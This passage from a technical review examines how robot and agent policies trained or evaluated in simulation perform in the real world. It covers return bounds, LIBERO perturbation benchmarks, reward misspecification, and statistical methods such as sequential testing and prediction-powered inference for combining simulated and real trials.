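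| Real test | The workspace where people recorded the training demonstrations | That workspace after someone rearranges the laboratory |

Sato and colleagues ran their real trials in the workspace where their policies had learned, so the conditions were close to the training data. The shirt-folding policy that failed after a laboratory was reorganised was still operating in the real world, but the new conditions were outside its training distribution.

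A policy trained only in simulation can also be inside its training distribution on a real robot, if the real friction, delays and images resemble ones that the randomised simulator produced. Success then shows that the policy can handle that robot in that laboratory, but not that it can handle conditions absent from both the simulator and the laboratory.

### A bound on the difference between two environments

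Theory offers a guarantee about how much a policy's return can change between a simulator and the real system. Mahajan and Zhang give a standard version, for rewards between 0 and R_max:

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ ε_P R_max/(1−γ)²

ε_R is the largest difference between the simulated and real rewards for any state and action. ε_P is the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

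The first term adds up the reward errors, which are at most ε_R per step and so total at most ε_R/(1−γ) after discounting. The second term accounts for reaching the wrong state. The future return from any state lies between 0 and R_max/(1−γ), so moving probability ε_P from the best next state to the worst loses at most ε_P R_max/(1−γ). This loss starts one step later, which multiplies it by γ, and it can recur at every step, which divides it by another 1−γ.

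Take γ = 0.99, ε_P = 0.01, ε_R = 0 and R_max = 1. The bound is then

0.99 × 0.01 × 1 / 0.01² = 99

A simulator that gets the rewards exactly right and the transitions 99% right has almost no guarantee, because the permitted error is 99 and the highest possible return is 1/(1−0.99) = 100.

Real losses can also be large. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step forever in simulation, with a discount factor of 0.99, but on hardware it has a 1% chance at each step of falling and earning nothing afterward. Its real return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50, half the simulated return. The bound is about twice this loss because it assumes the damage can recur at every step, although the robot can fall only once.

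Total variation distance is also a poor measure of error for many physical systems. If a simulator with no randomness puts a joint at 30.00 degrees and the real joint stops at exactly 30.01, the two distributions don't overlap, so their distance is 1, the same as for a much larger error. The bound on the error in return is then 9,900, even though the return cannot exceed 100. In addition, ε_R and ε_P are maxima over all states and actions, including those that the policy never encounters.

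The bound still shows how errors build up. Relative to the highest possible return, the transition term is γε_P/(1−γ), so the guarantee is useful only if ε_P is much smaller than 1−γ. With γ = 0.9, a 1% transition error can lower the return by at most 0.9 out of 10. With γ = 0.99, the transition error would have to be below about 0.05% to guarantee an error of no more than 5 out of 100, while a reward error of 0.01 per step lowers the return by at most 1 out of 100. For long tasks, correcting the dynamics therefore matters much more than correcting a reward error of the same size.

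The bound also holds for every policy, including one that training has fitted to the simulator's faults. If every policy's simulated return is within B of its real return, the policy with the highest simulated return is at most 2B worse in reality than the best one available. This guarantee could be useful for a short task with a very accurate simulator.

Neither term covers differences between simulated and real sensor readings. Mahajan and Zhang add a term for these differences, which grows with how sharply the policy's actions change when its inputs change. That sensitivity is hard to bound tightly for a large network that acts on camera images, so researchers usually change the conditions and measure the effect.

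### Small changes to a popular benchmark

Much of the controlled evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 on which many VLA policies score above 90%. Its main evaluation has 40 tabletop tasks in four suites. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as the training tasks, and differ only in the objects' starting positions, by so little that a person can barely see it. A high score therefore measures success on new draws from a very narrow distribution.

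Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with objects moved further, changed object appearances, reworded instructions, altered backgrounds and modified tasks. Moving objects and modifying tasks reduced success the most, often to nearly zero. With the objects moved, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded in the suite that tests different goals, while π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts. The effects of the other changes varied by policy and suite.

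Individual rollouts suggest that these policies learned a movement for each scene, which is enough to score well when the scenes hardly change. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

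*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table averages the published drops in success rate, in percentage points.

| What changed | Average drop | Smallest to largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Image noise | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 to 72 |
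| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background | 23 | 3 to 65 |

The ten policies include four versions of OpenVLA, so the averages give that family extra weight. But every policy lost at least 45 points when the arm started in a different pose, a change that a person controlling the arm remotely would hardly notice.

A camera on the robot's wrist seems to protect against viewpoint changes. When the main camera moved, the success rate fell from 97.1% to 59.7% for a version of OpenVLA with a wrist camera, and from 95.3% to 16.8% for a version without one. The wrist camera's mounting never changed in this test, so the result shows the value of a second input that stays familiar. A badly fitted wrist camera could cause a similar drop. The wrist camera did not help when the arm started in a new pose, where success was 37.2% with it and 43.7% without it.

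The fairly small drop for reworded instructions is limited evidence that policies can handle new wording, because a policy that ignores its instructions would also keep its score. When Fei and colleagues gave the policy with the wrist camera a blank instruction, its success on one suite barely changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. The scene alone was enough to identify the task in that suite, so the policy could score well without using the words. Ignoring language cannot fully explain the small drop, though, because a drop of 25 points still means that wording affects many policies.

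Conditions outside a laboratory often change together. Fei and colleagues measure whether two changes interact. Their measure is zero when the share of normal success left after both changes equals the product of the shares left after each change alone. For the policy with the wrist camera, a moved camera leaves 61% of normal success and a new starting pose leaves 38%. If the two changes don't interact, together they leave 24%, which is a success rate of about 23%. If they make each other worse, the success rate will be lower.

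### Later policies and a broader test

Later policies do much better on the same changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all LIBERO-Plus variants for its own policy, 2.1 points above π0.5. The 2025 collapses do not represent the current state of the field.

The totals still hide large differences between types of change. The policy in *ΔWAM* succeeded in 96.2% of attempts from new starting poses, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a new layout. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the policy ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80.03% across 10,030 variants. It scored about 94% under changes in lighting and background, but 65.67% with a moved camera and 60.77% from a new starting pose. The policy introduced in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) came fourth of 14 overall, but succeeded in only 9.8% of attempts after the camera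 moved. For anyone who plans to mount the camera differently, the moved-camera score is a better guide than the total.

These scores also depend on the policies' training data. According to *StarVLA-α* (2026), the official procedure trains policies only on standard LIBERO data and then tests them on the changed scenes without further adaptation. If a team also trained on scenes with moved cameras, its moved-camera test could become a test on new samples from the training distribution, and a higher score would no longer be evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar viewpoints. Even under the official procedure, developers can keep whichever designs score best on the seven known changes, which may make the score a weaker guide to performance under other changes.

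Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, extended the approach to faults in the robot's own sensing and control. They applied 22 changes to the 40 tasks, one at a time and at three strengths. Seven policies completed 93,800 rollouts in total. Their success rates were 79% to 97% under normal conditions and averaged 40% to 63% under the changes.

Partly blocking the view lowered success the most, to 33% of its normal rate on average. Success fell to 39% of normal with errors in the gripper's reported position, 48% with delayed actions, and 78% with irrelevant objects in the scene. All rollouts stopped after 220 steps, so a rollout could also count as a failure if the change only slowed the policy down.

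Some policies with nearly equal scores on the normal test were further apart under changed conditions. AVA-VLA scored 95% on the normal test and CogACT 94%, a difference of two rollouts in 200. Over 13,200 rollouts each under changed conditions, CogACT succeeded 58% of the time and AVA-VLA 50%.

A policy's results under a mild perturbation can be a poor guide to its results under a stronger one. With mild motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success and another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68%, so a test at that strength alone would have suggested they were equally robust. With medium blur, π0.5 kept 36%, and with strong blur 0.5%, while TBD-VLA still kept about 68% at both strengths.

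Chen and colleagues weight the 22 changes equally, and ten of them affect the camera images. A robot in a well-lit factory with a slow network connection might rarely encounter blur but constantly have delayed actions. Its operators would need to reweight the results to match their conditions.

These tests, all run in simulation, show that a policy is fragile there, but the same change may do more or less damage on hardware. In the comparison of three simulators with a real robot arm, only one simulator correctly ranked the kinds of change by how much they hurt performance.

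### Mixing colours beyond the simulator's range

In *Impact of Markov Decision Process Design on Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Krau, Mandlmaier and colleagues (2026) tested ink-mixing policies on real targets that the policies' simulators could not reach. They trained the policies to match a target colour by adding small amounts of cyan, magenta or yellow ink. On hardware, a person carried out each step with a pipette or a similar standard procedure, and a webcam measured the result in red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255. An attempt succeeded if all three values came within 7.5 of the target in at most five steps.

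The researchers compared three models of how inks mix. Linear interpolation averages the colour values, which is simple but physically wrong. The Kubelka–Munk model accounts for how pigments absorb and scatter light. The third model takes a weighted geometric mean of the light each ink reflects at each wavelength. The table shows the results on hardware for policies that received the target colour as an input.

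| Mixing model in training | Steps allowed in training | Tolerance in training | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 10 | 7 of 16 |
| Linear | 5 | 7.5 | 0 of 16 |
| Kubelka–Munk | 5 | 7.5 | 8 of 16 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 7.5 | 5 of 16 |

Under the strict training settings, the physics-based models reached up to 50% success and the linear model failed entirely. But when training allowed more steps and a looser tolerance, the linear model did almost as well as the best physics-based one. The effect of the dynamics model therefore depended on the other training choices, and the study doesn't show that realistic physics is necessary. Longer training episodes may have taught the policy to correct its mistakes using the measured colour, which would make accurate prediction less important.

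Krau and colleagues also searched every possible mixture in each simulator for the closest match to the four real targets. Reaching the targets would have required tolerances of 9 to 40, so none was reachable within 7.5. Every policy would therefore have scored 0% on them in simulation, including the one that succeeded half the time on hardware, which gives that policy a sim-to-real gap of −50 points. A simulated score of zero can therefore be due to the simulator's limits rather than the policy's.

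Each policy's 16 trials are four repeats of four colours, which provide less information than 16 different targets. The Kubelka–Munk policy failed every trial on two of the colours, so its 50% average implies that it succeeded in every trial on the other two, although the paper's text describes one of those as a typical failure. Either way, the result could be quite different with four other colours.

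Another policy shows how an average over tasks can mislead. It trained without access to the target colour, so it could not adjust its mixing to match. It still earned an average reward of 6.99 per episode in simulation, compared with 9.75 for an otherwise identical policy that had access to the target, but it failed all 16 trials on hardware.

### Simulators that learn from data

The colour simulators could not produce certain colours because of their equations. A neural network simulator is limited instead by its training data. It may generate convincing video of a situation absent from that data but get the outcome wrong.

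The simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* learned each real task from about 600 episodes in which a person moved the robot. To check whether its scores predict real ones, the researchers ran policies both in the simulator and on the robot from 20 starting arrangements per task, drawn from the simulator's training distribution. The scores correlated strongly from these familiar starting points, but the correlation may be much weaker when an object starts in a part of the table that the recordings rarely covered.

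A rollout can start in a familiar state and still reach unfamiliar ones. A new policy may push harder than the person in the recordings did, or approach from another side, and the simulator then has to predict the result with hardly any data on that action. Policies that behave like the recordings will get more accurate scores than unusual ones, which could make comparisons unfair. To measure this, researchers could keep some arrangements and styles of movement out of the simulator's training data and report the correlation between simulated and real-world scores separately for those cases.

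### When the reward no longer represents the objective

The reward, as well as the policy, can fail in new conditions. A designer checks that a reward leads to good behaviour in the training environments, but many different rewards would pass that check. They may give completely different values to a situation that those environments never included.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, but only in the environments the designer wrote it for. In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly, using dirt paths where possible and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. On a map with lava, a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through it.

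The researchers assume that a reward is a weighted sum w·φ, where φ counts features of a route, such as the number of grass cells, and w gives their weights. Alice's true weights are w*, and she writes w̃. The main assumption is that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true weights in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ holds the average feature counts of the routes that a robot would take in training if it followed w̃. A larger β means that Alice is better at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible set of true weights w:

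P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before it receives Alice's reward. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards that Alice could have written.

The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever reward Alice writes, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns something about dirt and grass from her reward but nothing about lava. Even if she wrote a lava weight of zero, the robot would treat that zero as uninformative.

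The robot then needs a rule for acting under this uncertainty. Suppose the target is worth 1 and each dirt cell subtracts 0.1. A direct route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses nine dirt cells. With a lava weight of zero, the direct route scores 0.6 and the detour 0.1. If the robot considers lava weights of −2, 0 and 2 equally likely, the direct route scores −1.4, 0.6 or 2.6, which still averages 0.6. A robot that maximises the average will therefore cross the lava. A robot that compares the worst cases will choose the detour, because the detour always scores 0.1 and the direct route could score −1.4.

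Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning of this kind on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. The worst-case robot entered lava less often than a robot that optimized the reward as written. The method also worked in a harder version where the robot had only 50 numerical readings per cell and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The robot that optimized the reward as written was more likely to enter lava because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The worst-case robot's inference was harder because it relied on routes planned with the labels, and the labels are not a linear function of the raw readings.

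The method can also help when two measurements agree in training but differ later. In another version, two sensors correctly identified the target on the training maps, but on the test maps one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. Alice's reward used the sensor that mistook lava for the target. A reward using the other sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

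This depends on strong assumptions. One of the candidate rewards must closely approximate the true reward, which may not be a weighted sum of the available features. The robot must know which environments Alice had in mind. Her errors must be simple and random, as the model assumes, whereas real designers make systematic mistakes, such as the collision penalties that were far too small in the driving papers. The calculation also requires solving a planning problem for many candidate rewards, which is manageable on a small grid but not for a humanoid.

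A cautious robot can miss rewards. In the example above, it would have avoided the unfamiliar cell even if the cell had been worth 2 points. The researchers suggest asking the designer about unfamiliar cases instead of always avoiding them. Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome counts as zero. Of the several reference points the researchers tried, the average behaviour in training worked best on their maps, but they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

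A high return in new conditions is weak evidence of good behaviour, because nobody has checked that the reward still represents the objective there. Singh and colleagues showed that a useful reward may differ from the designer's goal because the learner is limited. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a reward may also differ from the goal because the designer is limited, and such errors can stay hidden until the environment changes.

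### The same analysis for language-model agents

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose applying the division into observation, action, transition and reward to software agents that use language models to call tools. Observations change when users make typing errors or write in another language, actions change when several tools have similar names, and transitions change when a tool times out or returns incomplete data. Their clearest evidence concerns language: GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in its settings in the user's language, which the software could not accept. For reward, Liu and colleagues claim that agents typically overfit to accuracy and ignore latency and cost, so an agent with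 a high benchmark score may be too slow or expensive to use. They cite other work for this claim and do not test it, but a benchmark that records only correct answers does give the same score whether an agent makes one paid call or 50. They recommend tests with redundant tools that differ in price and speed, which would show whether an agent takes either into account.

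## How many real trials a claim needs, and what simulated trials can add

A robot that succeeds in eight of ten attempts has a measured success rate of 80%, but its true rate under the same conditions could easily be 60% or 90%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates, using a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. For a measured rate p̂ in n independent trials, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is

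[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Eight successes in ten give an interval from 49% to 94%.

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval for a success rate takes roughly four times as many trials. Even if a policy never fails, a factory needs 59 trials to be 95% confident that the policy's true success rate is at least 95%, because a policy with a true rate of exactly 95% would succeed 59 times in a row about 5% of the time.

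Comparing two policies takes more trials still. To detect a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test finds it, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

Detecting the difference between an 80% and a 70% success rate takes about 290 trials per policy, using a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. Detecting 80% against 50% takes 36 trials per policy, and 80% against 75% takes about 1,090. If a team runs only ten trials each of an 80% policy and a 70% policy, the worse policy will score higher 22% of the time and tie another 18%.

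Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) say in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that evaluations usually use 20 to 40 real trials. That is enough to detect large differences between policies, but not the modest differences many papers claim.

### The uncertainty in a gap

A sim-to-real gap combines two measured scores, so its uncertainty includes both. With success rates p_s and p_r from n_s simulated and n_r real trials, run independently, its standard error is

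√(p_s(1−p_s)/n_s + p_r(1−p_r)/n_r)

If a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials and 70% of 20 real ones, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. Nearly all of this margin comes from the real trials, so a million more simulated trials would barely change it.

The picking policy of Cui and colleagues scored 83.2 ± 7.9% on the robot and 79.9 ± 1.1% in simulation, about 3 points lower. If both margins are 95% intervals, the true simulation score could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points below the robot score to 5 points above it. The results are therefore compatible with no gap, but also with a simulator that underestimates the policy by ten points.

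The real margin of error is also wider than the ±4.6 points that 250 independent trials would give, because ten trials with each of 25 objects provide less information than one trial with each of 250 objects. The same was true of the repeated colours in the ink-mixing tests.

### Blind comparisons in matched bundles

The Toyota Research Institute designed the study in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* to detect smaller differences than most robot studies can. A large behaviour model is a network trained on demonstrations of many tasks, here about 1,700 hours of them. The researchers compared the pretrained model, versions of it fine-tuned on single tasks, and policies trained from scratch on one task.

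They ran their blind, randomised trials in bundles. For each bundle, an evaluator set up one starting arrangement by matching the live camera view to a reference image, then ran every policy once from it. Because each bundle contained every policy, a gradual change in lighting affected all the policies about equally. Blind testing kept the evaluator's expectations from influencing when they stopped a run or whether they counted it as a success.

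The Toyota researchers ran each policy 50 times in the real world and 200 times in simulation per task and condition, for totals of 1,800 real rollouts and over 47,000 simulated ones. Pooled across tasks, the fine-tuned models beat the single-task policies. But on individual tasks from the pretraining data, under normal conditions, the advantage was statistically significant in only two of three real tasks and three of 16 simulated ones. The researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, since many of the effects in this study were visible only with unusually large samples.

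Training again with the same method but a different random seed produces a different network, which may be better or worse. More rollouts of one network don't remove this source of chance, and the study's intervals don't account for it because they cover only the networks the team tested. A claim that one training method beats another therefore needs several trained networks per method and enough rollouts of each.

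### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

The sample size formula assumes that the team fixes the number of trials in advance. In practice, researchers look at early results and are tempted to stop when one policy is ahead. If two policies are equally good and a team runs an ordinary 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches of trials, it will wrongly declare a winner about 19% of the time.

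A sequential test allows repeated checking without this inflation. One simple version places imaginary bets on matched pairs of trials and ignores pairs in which both policies succeed or both fail. The team starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each pair, bets 40% of its current wealth on the new policy. Its wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if only the new policy succeeds and by 0.6 if only the old one does.

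If the policies are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely and the average wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The team can check after every pair and stop once wealth reaches 20, which can happen after nine straight wins at the earliest.

The Toyota study used a more refined sequential test for success rates. It compared three policies in pairs on each task and tightened the threshold for each comparison to keep the overall chance of finding a false difference below 5%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) proposes a test that stops after close to the minimum possible number of trials. In one comparison over several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated rollouts. Sequential tests save the most trials when one policy is clearly better, but no stopping rule can reliably distinguish an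 80% success rate from a 70% one in ten trials.

### Partial credit

A success rate counts an attempt that completes 11 of 12 steps as a failure, just like one in which the robot never moves. A graded score distinguishes the two, which can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and the robot attempts every step even after a failure. If one policy completes each step 90% of the time and another 85%, they finish the whole task in 35% and 20% of attempts. Detecting that difference takes about 130 trials per policy, while detecting the difference in the average share of steps completed takes about 70.

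The Toyota evaluators scored task completion on each long task as the share of yes-or-no milestones reached. On five long real tasks, the fine-tuned models had significantly better success rates on two and significantly better task completion on four. On five long simulated tasks under changed conditions, they had significantly better success rates on one and significantly better task completion on four. Task completion may have shown more significant differences partly because the team compared it with a t-test, which limits false positives less strictly than the test it used for success rates.

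Partial credit requires a rubric that somebody has to justify. In the apple-slicing task, coring the apple earns as much credit as putting a cloth on a shelf. Badithela and colleagues give 0.5 for grasping an object, 0.75 for grasping it but failing to release it over the target, and 1 for finishing. A policy that always grasps the object but always fails to release it over the target would average 0.75. A policy that finishes 70% of attempts and never grasps the object in the rest would average 0.70, even though the first policy never finishes the task.

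Graded scores also require more human judgments. When a second group of Toyota reviewers checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts, they disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases and with the recorded answers to 6.3% of the rubric questions.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines partial credit with early stopping. Its method, N-SCORE, compares policies sequentially on general measures of progress while controlling the rate of false positives. In tests on data from over 4,500 hardware rollouts, it needed fewer trials than existing methods. N-SCORE cannot determine whether the rubric gives credit for the right things.

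### What the Toyota simulator got wrong

On two Toyota tasks, moving a kiwi to the centre of the table and turning a mug upright, results were better on the real robot than in simulation. The simulator stopped every rollout at a fixed time, while human operators let the real robot continue until it succeeded, became dangerous or got stuck. The researchers therefore also rescored the real rollouts with the simulator's time limit.

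| Task and policy | Simulation | Real robot | Real robot, simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi, single-task | 13.5% | 44% | 20% |
| Kiwi, pretrained | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Kiwi, fine-tuned | 9% | 82% | 70% |
| Mug, single-task | 37.5% | 84% | 46% |
| Mug, pretrained | 48.5% | 56% | 28% |
| Mug, fine-tuned | 46.5% | 88% | 50% |

Only the pretrained rows compare the same network in simulation and on hardware, because the team trained separate single-task and fine-tuned policies for each. On the mug task, the pretrained model's gap is −7.5 points under the original time limits, with a margin of about 15 points. Those limits gave the real trials more time, which hid a gap in the opposite direction. When both use the same time limit, the gap is +20.5 points, with a margin of about 14.

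In the kiwi task, the fine-tuned policies often failed to move from the starting pose in simulation but started almost at once on hardware. The time limit doesn't explain these results. Nearly motionless opening frames made up 11.7% of the simulated demonstration data but only 3.3% of the real data, which probably taught the policies to wait. A team choosing by simulated score would have preferred the single-task approach, though fine-tuning did much better on the real robot.

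### Correcting many simulated scores with a few real ones

Errors like these need not make simulated scores useless. If a team runs some conditions both in the simulator and on the robot, it can measure the simulator's average error and correct for it:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The estimate is the sum of two averages. The first is the mean of the simulated scores f_j over N extra conditions. The second is the mean difference Y_i − f_i over n paired conditions, where Y_i is the real score and f_i is the simulated score.

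If both sets of conditions are drawn at random from the conditions of interest, the expected value of the corrected estimate is E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y], the true real-world mean. This holds even if the simulator is badly biased. If it adds 30 points to every score, both simulated averages rise by 30 and the increases cancel. The correction also removes the inflation that comes from choosing a policy by its simulated score, as long as the team runs the paired trials after making the choice.

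The variance determines whether the simulator is worth using. With independent draws, it is

Var(μ̂) = σ_f²/N + σ_d²/n

where σ_f² is the variance of the simulated scores and σ_d² is the variance of the paired differences Y − f. If σ_Y² is the variance of the real scores and ρ is the correlation between paired scores, then

σ_d² = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

The real trials alone would give a variance of σ_Y²/n. Simulated trials are easy to run, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The correction then helps if σ_d² is smaller than σ_Y². If simulated and real scores have equal variance, this requires a correlation between them above 0.5.

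Badithela and colleagues based their evaluation method, SureSim, on this idea, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference. They tested two policies on a robot arm, using about 120 real objects, a simulated copy of each, and more simulated objects from an existing collection. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The second was π0, fine-tuned on seven objects. They evaluated π0 once with four starting positions and once without the hardest of them. The standard errors below are calculated from the published variances for 60 paired trials, leaving out the small term for the extra simulations.

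| Policy | Correlation ρ | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Standard error, real only | Standard error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.030 |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

In the last row, adding the simulator makes the estimate less precise. The robot averaged 0.98 in the real trials, so its scores varied little, and the variation in the simulator's scores was unrelated to that in the real ones. The corrected estimate from 60 real trials is about as precise as an ordinary average over 29 real trials.

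A small average error in the simulator is a poor guide to whether simulated trials can replace real ones. The average error was nearly the same in the first and last rows, at 0.06 and 0.05, but the simulator helped in one case and did harm in the other. With four positions, its average error for π0 was only 0.005, yet it helped less than it did with the tomato policy.

### What SureSim saves, and on what conditions

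SureSim's main version differs slightly from the formula above because it averages the simulated scores over the paired conditions as well as the extra ones. Its intervals have guaranteed coverage for any score between 0 and 1, even in small samples. At 90% confidence, the interval for the tomato policy shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. Compared with testing only on the robot, SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials for the tomato policy and over 20% fewer for π0 with four positions. The variance formula suggests a reduction of nearly half for the tomato policy, but intervals that are valid for any distribution of scores have to be wider.

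Running more simulations cannot reduce the number of real trials needed much further, because the term σ_d²/n depends only on the paired trials. With π0, SureSim's interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 extra simulations. Improving the pairing between real and simulated trials helps more. To do this, the researchers used the same random seed for both and, for each real starting position, averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions, which made the simulated score depend less on luck.

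The guarantee requires the paired trials to represent the conditions the claim covers. If a simulator overrates a policy by 10 points on a laboratory table and by 40 in kitchens, a correction measured on the table leaves a kitchen estimate 30 points too high. SureSim's experiments meet this requirement only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection. In the test with four positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.772 on the extra ones. If the extra objects really were harder, the corrected estimate is too low for the original set.

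The real and simulated rubrics also differed. An object that slipped from the gripper earned 0.25 on the robot and nothing in simulation. The correction accounts for the average effect of this mismatch, but any variation the mismatch adds to the differences between real and simulated scores widens the interval.

### Betting on the next real result

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, question whether the simulator closest to reality is always the most useful for estimating real-world performance. They point out that domain randomisation trains good policies in deliberately inaccurate simulators, and argue that a varied set of inaccurate simulators could also be useful for evaluation if it helps predict real scores.

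The method keeps a running estimate τ of the real mean. Before each real trial, a set of simulators predicts whether the next score will be above or below τ, and the algorithm places an imaginary bet b between 0 and 1. The final estimate is the average of the real scores weighted by these bets. If every bet is 1, it is the ordinary average.

The practical version sets the bet at

b = λ|m − τ|/v, up to a maximum of 1

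where m and v are the bank's predicted mean and variance, and λ is a caution setting between 0 and 1. Simulators that have predicted past results well count for more in m and v. With λ = 1, m = 0.70 and v = 0.25, a running estimate of 0.50 leads to a bet of 0.8, but an estimate of 0.68 leads to a bet of only 0.08. Once the estimate is near the bank's prediction, new results hardly move it. This steadies the estimate if the prediction is good and holds it in the wrong place if the prediction is bad.

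The paper's first theorem states the trade-off. Let w_t be trial t's share of the total weight, σ_t² the variance of its score given that weight, and β_t the difference between its expected score given that weight and the true mean. The weighted estimate has a lower expected squared error than the ordinary average of n trials if and only if

σ²/n − Σ w_t²σ_t² > (Σ w_tβ_t)²

The left side is the reduction in variance and the right side is the squared bias. If the variance is 0.003 for the ordinary average and 0.001 for betting, betting has the lower mean squared error as long as its bias is below √0.002, or about 4.5 percentage points.

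The condition is hard to check in practice, and the proof treats the scores as independent once the weights are known. The algorithm doesn't guarantee this independence, because each bet depends on earlier scores. Unequal weights also don't help by themselves, because equal weights give the lowest variance when all trials have the same variance and the weights don't depend on the results. Any gain must come from how the bets change with the running estimate, and so from useful information in the bank. Computing the ideal bet would require knowing the true mean, which is what is being estimated, and Mahboob and colleagues have no guarantee of how close the practical bet comes to the ideal one.

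In their most striking test, they measured how accurately a real arm moved a bucket to a target, and replaced the simulators with banks of made-up probability distributions that involved no physics. Most banks gave more accurate estimates than the ordinary average, especially in later rounds, but one deliberately biased towards low values did not. The evidence is limited because the 90 test sequences of 30 trials overlapped and all came from the same 119 trials, which were also used to calculate the "true" mean.

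In a second test, a simulated humanoid stood in for the real robot, and the bank held ten simulators with different physical settings, none of which matched the humanoid's. Their estimates were at first worse than those from the made-up distributions but soon became better, so relevant physics was useful even without an exact match.

On the humanoid task, the researchers' reconstruction of SureSim did worse than the ordinary average when it had 30 paired trials and 20 extra simulations. With thousands of extra simulations, it matched the betting method. The first result is weak evidence against SureSim, because 20 extra simulations are too few for the simple form of the estimator to beat the ordinary average. If simulated and real scores both have variance σ², the estimator's variance is at least σ²/20, compared with σ²/30 for the average of the 30 real trials.

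The betting method's imaginary wealth can warn a team that the bank doesn't predict real scores. The wealth grows when the bets are right, and if the bank has no predictive advantage, it has at most a 5% chance of finishing at 20 or higher. High wealth is evidence that the bank predicts real scores, but it isn't the probability that the estimate is more accurate. The method also gives a single estimate with no confidence interval, so a team that must show a success rate of at least 95% would still need an interval from real or paired trials.
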